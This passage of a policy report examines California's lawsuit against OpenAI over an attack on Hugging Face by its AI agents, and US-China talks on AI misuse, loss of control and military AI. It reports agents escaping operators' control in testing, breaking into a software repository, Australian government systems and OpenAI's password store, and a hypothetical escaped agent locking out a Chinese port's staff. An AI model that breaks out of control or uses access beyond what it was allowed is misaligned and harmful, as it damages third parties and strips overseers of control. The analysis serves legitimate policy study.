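SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, so California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under older laws on 16 November 2026, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general had told the company that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

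The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* treats what the agents did as OpenAI's own conduct. It refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive, removed their safeguards for testing, put them in a flawed environment and failed to watch them. This argument does not require proof of the agents' motives.

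The complaint supports this with other incidents. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those cases, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) reports that agents had entered a widely used software repository, taken data from Australian government websites and gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords. A record of earlier incidents would make it harder for OpenAI to call the Hugging Face attack a surprise. This argument is weaker if most of the 80 incidents were trivial or came after July, and the complaint says that OpenAI has not given the state enough detail to judge.

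The unfair-competition claim is mainly about OpenAI telling the public that it tested models under strict control, so it would be weaker against a company that had made no such promise. The nuisance claim is about the danger itself, and would apply even to a company that had been honest about its poor safeguards. That makes it the more important claim for future loss-of-control cases, though a court has yet to decide whether tests of AI agents can be a public nuisance.

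OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The reply may persuade people that other companies deserve scrutiny too, but it could also weaken OpenAI's defence by suggesting that the problem was foreseeable.

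The fines may matter less than the other remedies. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation by both for each of a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. The state is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. The court could require better isolation and monitoring, which might have stopped the agents.

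If California won, developers would have a strong reason to contain their tests. They might also become more cautious about publishing warnings, since the complaint cites OpenAI's own statements about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that the company knew of the danger. Mandatory incident reports would reduce this problem, because a company could no longer protect itself by staying silent.

### Who is responsible for what

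| Category | Who is bound? | Main instruments | What triggers a duty? | How do authorities check compliance? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Developers of the largest models | EU AI Act and code; SB 53; New York's law from 2027; general laws on nuisance and deception | Training a model above a threshold, releasing it, or a serious incident | Developers' own tests and reports, backed by fines and lawsuits | Incidents in internal tests that injure nobody |
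| Misuse | The wrongdoer, and developers of the largest models | Criminal law; the same AI laws | A crime, or a model with dangerous abilities | Police investigations; developers' tests and reports | Attackers protected by a foreign state; copies of open-weight models |
| Autonomous weapons | States, their armed forces and individual commanders | International humanitarian law; national rules such as the US directive | Developing or buying a weapon; planning an attack | Mostly the armed forces' own legal reviews and investigations | No treaty specific to these weapons, and little outside inspection |

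A developer may have duties related to both loss of control and human misuse for the same model. For autonomous weapons, only the armed forces routinely check compliance. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review whether a new weapon would be lawful, but not to publish the result. The United States has not joined the protocol and conducts reviews under its own policy.

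### When an army uses a civilian model

Suppose an army buys targeting software built on a general-purpose model. The software misidentifies an ambulance depot as a military vehicle park, an officer approves the target, and the strike kills 12 people. The model's developer, the software company, the officer and the state all contributed to the deaths.

The state bears the main responsibility. If the strike broke international humanitarian law, the state owes reparations no matter who wrote the software. But a court could hardly convict the officer for an honest mistake.

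The AI laws add little. The developer still has duties under the EU's AI Act because it also sells the model to civilians, but the code's four risks do not include mistakes in choosing military targets. SB 53 excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". This exclusion is hard to apply, because the developer has to assess its risks in advance, while people may argue for years about whether a strike was lawful. It also doesn't mention foreign governments, so a developer could in theory have to assess a foreign army's use of its model but not the Pentagon's.

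Victims could try to sue the companies. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a military supplier can escape liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about. This defence suits a general-purpose model less well than a helicopter part, because nobody specified the model's behaviour precisely. A developer that had told the military its model was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, as Anthropic did, would at least have given a warning. Judges are also reluctant to examine combat decisions, so a court might dismiss a case before considering the software.

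Contracts can partly fill the gap, because an army and its suppliers can agree in advance who will test the model on military data, keep the records and investigate mistakes. But the families of the 12 people killed are not parties to the contract and may never be allowed to read it.

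## What have the United States and China agreed on each category?

The United States and China have put very little in writing about any of the three categories. They have made one joint statement on nuclear weapons, set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Officials from the two countries have usually given different accounts of their meetings.

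| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Talks on AI safety, with complaints about misuse, including by China | Support for a central UN role, and a protest against American restrictions on Chinese AI |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No AI in the White House fact sheet; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of keeping models from non-state actors | A "constructive exchange" on AI and an agreement to start a dialogue |
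| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | An "AI Dialogue" and an incident channel; joint prevention of misuse; human control of AI |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent | Closer coordination on AI safety, and human control of AI |

Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years, according to the aisafetychina newsletter's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. When talks resumed, economic officials ran them. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced that the first session had taken place in September as part of trade consultations. The session came about four months after the Beijing summit, although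 Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks.

The change of officials affects what the talks can achieve. A treasury or commerce ministry deals with companies and trade, so it is well placed to discuss how developers test and release models, but it has no authority over the armed forces.

### Misuse: a shared enemy, but no shared plan

In Geneva, American officials named the Chinese government among those misusing AI. In 2026, Bessent spoke about non-state actors, whom neither government has to defend. After the Beijing summit, he called planned talks on "AI protocols" one of its three most important achievements and said the talks were meant to stop powerful models from spreading to such groups.

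That was an American aim, not a joint commitment. The Chinese announcement confirmed the dialogue but listed no topics. Even the White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), leaves out AI, though it covers aircraft, beef and rare earths.

In its statement after the September summit, China did mention misuse, saying the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). This wording is broader than Bessent's because it does not specify who the wrongdoers are, so Chinese officials could apply it to a criminal gang or to an American intelligence agency.

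Open-weight models are the main practical obstacle. Neither government can keep China's Kimi K3.1 Pro from non-state actors, because anyone can already download it. The two governments could still agree to test future models for dangerous abilities before release. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for such tests, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But exchanging test practices would not oblige either government to stop a company from publishing a model.

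China may resist anything that looks like an American veto over its models. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai includes AI-enabled fraud and cyberattacks among the subjects suited to cooperation. She also warns that AI security should not become an excuse for restricting open-source models, and that China would not accept rules defined only by the United States, aisafetychina reports. Bessent's remarks show why she might worry. He was asking for China's help against misuse, but on 20 November he also said that American companies had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

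Police cooperation might be easier. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi said that joint work against telecommunications and online fraud had produced good results and could go further, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Gangs already use AI to imitate voices, and investigators could exchange evidence about these gangs without discussing how either country builds its models.

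### Loss of control: the incident channel

On loss of control, Chinese officials have mostly stated the principle that AI should remain under human control. China repeated this in statements in September and November but did not define control or explain how a developer should maintain it. American officials have concentrated on a mechanism, the incident channel. The White House announced the channel after Bessent had proposed it to Chinese officials the weekend before the September summit.

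The two governments described the channel in almost identical terms, apart from the name of the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the White House statement as referring to "SI incidents", from Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and the Chinese statement as referring to "AI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but that Chinese officials kept saying "AI".

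This may be only a difference of vocabulary, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But researchers usually use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people. Officials who understood the term in the researchers' sense might not report an accident with a simple targeting program, even though their counterparts would expect them to.

The channel is meant to prevent one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. The hotline between Washington and Moscow, opened in 1963, served this purpose during the Six-Day War of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft were flying towards the ship. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the aircraft were about to join the war.

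An AI incident could be just as easy to misread. Suppose an American company is testing hacking agents, and some of them escape and break into the computers of a port near Shanghai. Chinese officials see American servers locking the port's staff out of their accounts, which looks like preparation for a blockade. From an alert, they could learn that the agents came from a company's test, that nobody had ordered the attack, and which internet addresses to block. This would reduce the danger of retaliation and help the port recover.

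### What counts as an incident?

Neither government has said publicly what would trigger an alert, who would receive it or what the recipient should do next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

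Existing thresholds would not work well. Under California's threshold for catastrophic risk, the July attack would not have triggered an alert even if Hugging Face had been a Chinese company. If the governments instead reported every loss of control during testing, officials might miss an urgent alert among the rest. OpenAI alone has counted more than 80 such incidents, and if ten companies in each country had as many, officials would have more than 1,600 alerts to read.

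A threshold based on borders would suit the channel's purpose better. Each government would report any incident in which an AI system from its own country entered computers in the other without permission, however small the damage. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, the United States would have had to report the incident under a threshold based on borders, even though California's threshold would have excluded it.

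The channel also depends on what companies know and how soon they tell their governments. In July, OpenAI could not have alerted American officials in time because it was unaware of the attack. California's law usually gives companies 15 days to report an incident they know about, and a foreign government might retaliate before then. For the channel to be useful, both countries would need their companies to report incidents faster.

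A government would also have to be willing to admit a failure. An alert might embarrass a leading company, reveal what its unreleased models can do, or support a claim for damages. The two governments could make admissions easier by agreeing that sending an alert does not mean accepting blame, but they have not published any such understanding.

### Weapons: from nuclear launch to "any military decisions"

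The clearest agreement so far concerns nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, then US president Joe Biden and Chinese president Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the commitment, so neither can easily deny it.

The Lima statement covers the decision to launch, but not the information a leader bases it on. An AI system could still analyse satellite images, judge that missiles were on their way and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide would formally be in control but might have little chance to find a mistake. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He proposes that the two countries agree on red lines for AI within those systems and invite Britain, France and Russia to join the 2024 commitment, aisafetychina reports.

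The Shenzhen summit may have extended the principle to other weapons. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also quotes a third version, that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

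These versions would have very different effects. If a person had to take part in every military decision, an army could not let a drone choose which tank to attack. Navies might have to give up the automatic mode of missile-defence guns, which the United States is very unlikely to accept. If the rule covered only the launch of a major operation, a general could order an offensive in which 1,000 drones each chose their own targets and still comply, because a person had started the operation.

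China has not publicly confirmed any of the three versions. In Xinhua's account of the meeting, Xi calls for AI to remain under human control, which could include weapons, but the account does not mention a military agreement. Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that, nine days after the summit, neither side had explained how the military pledge would work. It is therefore safer to treat the pledge as Bessent's description of a conversation than as an agreed rule.

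That same week in Geneva, the United States opposed negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, as *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (The Straits Times, 2026) had predicted on the first day of the UN conference. The conference ended with only a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites a campaign group's estimate that only about a dozen countries oppose a binding agreement.

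The American positions in Shenzhen and Geneva are consistent, because the United States prefers voluntary norms to treaties and a spoken understanding between two presidents is voluntary. But together they suggest that the pledge is narrow. If the United States meant to involve a person in every military decision, a treaty with the same requirement would restrict it little further. Other possible explanations are that it objects to being bound by any treaty or doubts that others would comply. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right until the United States publishes the wording.

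Trump and Xi also missed an opportunity to follow Sun's proposal. On 19 November they met Vladimir Putin, and the three leaders declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but gave no date. Reuters' summary of the declaration mentions energy, UN reform and the immunity of officials from international courts, but no commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Repeating the Lima wording would have extended that commitment to Russia, which has the most nuclear warheads.

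At the September summit, the two governments also agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This less noticed measure might help in a military crisis. If an autonomous drone strayed across a border, a call between commanders would probably be more useful than an alert sent to a treasury department.

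### Which category offers the best prospects?

Experts disagree about where the two countries should start. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sees the best prospects in military AI, while the Institute for Security and Technology favours starting with loss of control. Participants in a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have emphasised misuse by non-state actors. The choice depends on how much the two governments' interests overlap, what each would have to reveal and whether each could check the other's conduct.

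| Category | Shared interest | What each side might have to reveal | Could the other side check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state actors | Terrorists and criminals threaten both | Methods of testing models; information about suspects | Partly, by testing released models |
| Loss of control | An escaped agent could damage either country | Failures at leading companies | Hardly, for models that companies use only internally |
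| Military AI | Neither wants to start a war by accident | How weapons and command systems work | Hardly, because software can change overnight |

**Military AI** has the highest stakes, since a mistake could lead to war between two nuclear powers. It is also the only category with a joint commitment to build on. Lonergan points out that both governments worry about AI in nuclear decisions, and that China warned of "strategic miscalculation" and escalation in a 2021 position paper. Armies guard how their weapons work more closely than companies guard their models, so the two governments might agree on simple rules that need no inspection, such as keeping a person in charge of nuclear launches, long before they agree on what a drone's software may do.

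Neither government gains from **loss of control**, in which an AI system ignores its operators. A state may secretly want better cyberweapons or drones, but it has no use for an agent that nobody can direct. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Chinese think tank, warns that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It argues that only China and the United States have the means to lead the world towards effective rules, aisafetychina reports.

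Cooperation on loss of control could still reveal commercial and military secrets. To explain why an agent escaped, a company might have to describe how it trained the agent, and a rival could use that description to build a better agent. The governments also have to agree that the danger is serious enough to justify that risk, and many experts doubt that it is.

Cooperation on **misuse by non-state actors** can begin with smaller steps than in the other categories. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua researcher who called it the most promising place to start, recommends narrow work where both sides clearly share a risk, including exchanges on testing, exercises and a common vocabulary. She considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, EconoTimes reports. For example, two laboratories could compare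 how they judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make a virus, without exchanging the answers themselves.

This approach is weak because it avoids the two governments' complaints about each other. An agreement about criminals and terrorists would not cover state-sponsored hacking such as the 2025 campaign run with Claude. Hackers who work both for a government and for themselves would also be a problem, because the government could protect them by calling them an internal matter.

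What the United States and China have agreed on so far doesn't match the experts' reasoning very well. They have no specific joint measure on misuse, although it looks like the easiest category to discuss. On loss of control, they have set up a channel but agreed on no rules. Their only joint wording on what humans must control concerns weapons, the most secret subject. One explanation is that the nuclear statement required almost no concession, since neither government wanted to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Keeping models from criminals would require a larger one, because China would have to reconsider its open-weight models.

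### Building confidence without arms control

Lonergan classes the dialogue and the incident channel as voluntary confidence-building measures, which could reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Lonergan argues that they are not arms control, because they do not limit either country's AI, alter the balance of power or include any means of enforcement or verification. As a confidence-building measure, the channel would succeed if a single alert prevented a retaliation, even if it did not slow AI development.

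*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports a more self-interested argument from former American officials, who said talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument might persuade Americans who distrust China to support talks, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to say less.

Sceptics doubt that either government will put safety ahead of winning. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and in September he was reluctant to add guardrails that might weaken America's lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. George Chen, a consultant, considers farm trade much easier to advance than AI or chip controls (quoted in Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Writing about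 the May summit in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the Council on Foreign Relations similarly described the new trade and investment boards as a way to manage the relationship that left the hardest questions, including AI, "outside the room".

A channel also doesn't help if one side won't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. China may have refused because it did not want to talk under pressure, and it could do the same after an AI incident. Frequent practice would help. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow have exchanged test messages every hour, so they would notice quickly if it failed. The American and Chinese governments could hold a similar drill with an invented incident, for which they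 would also have to decide who answers.

The sceptics are right that the agreements so far constrain neither country. But the talks are not necessarily worthless, since a single day of talks in 2024 came only six months before the Lima statement. Fudan University's AI governance centre (2026) credited the Beijing summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. Pragmatic talks should by now have settled some practical matters, such as what counts as a serious incident.

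The governments had promised another exchange for November, which Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called the next round of the dialogue. Bessent expected the Shenzhen summit to advance it. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session or published any result since Bessent's interview on 20 November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
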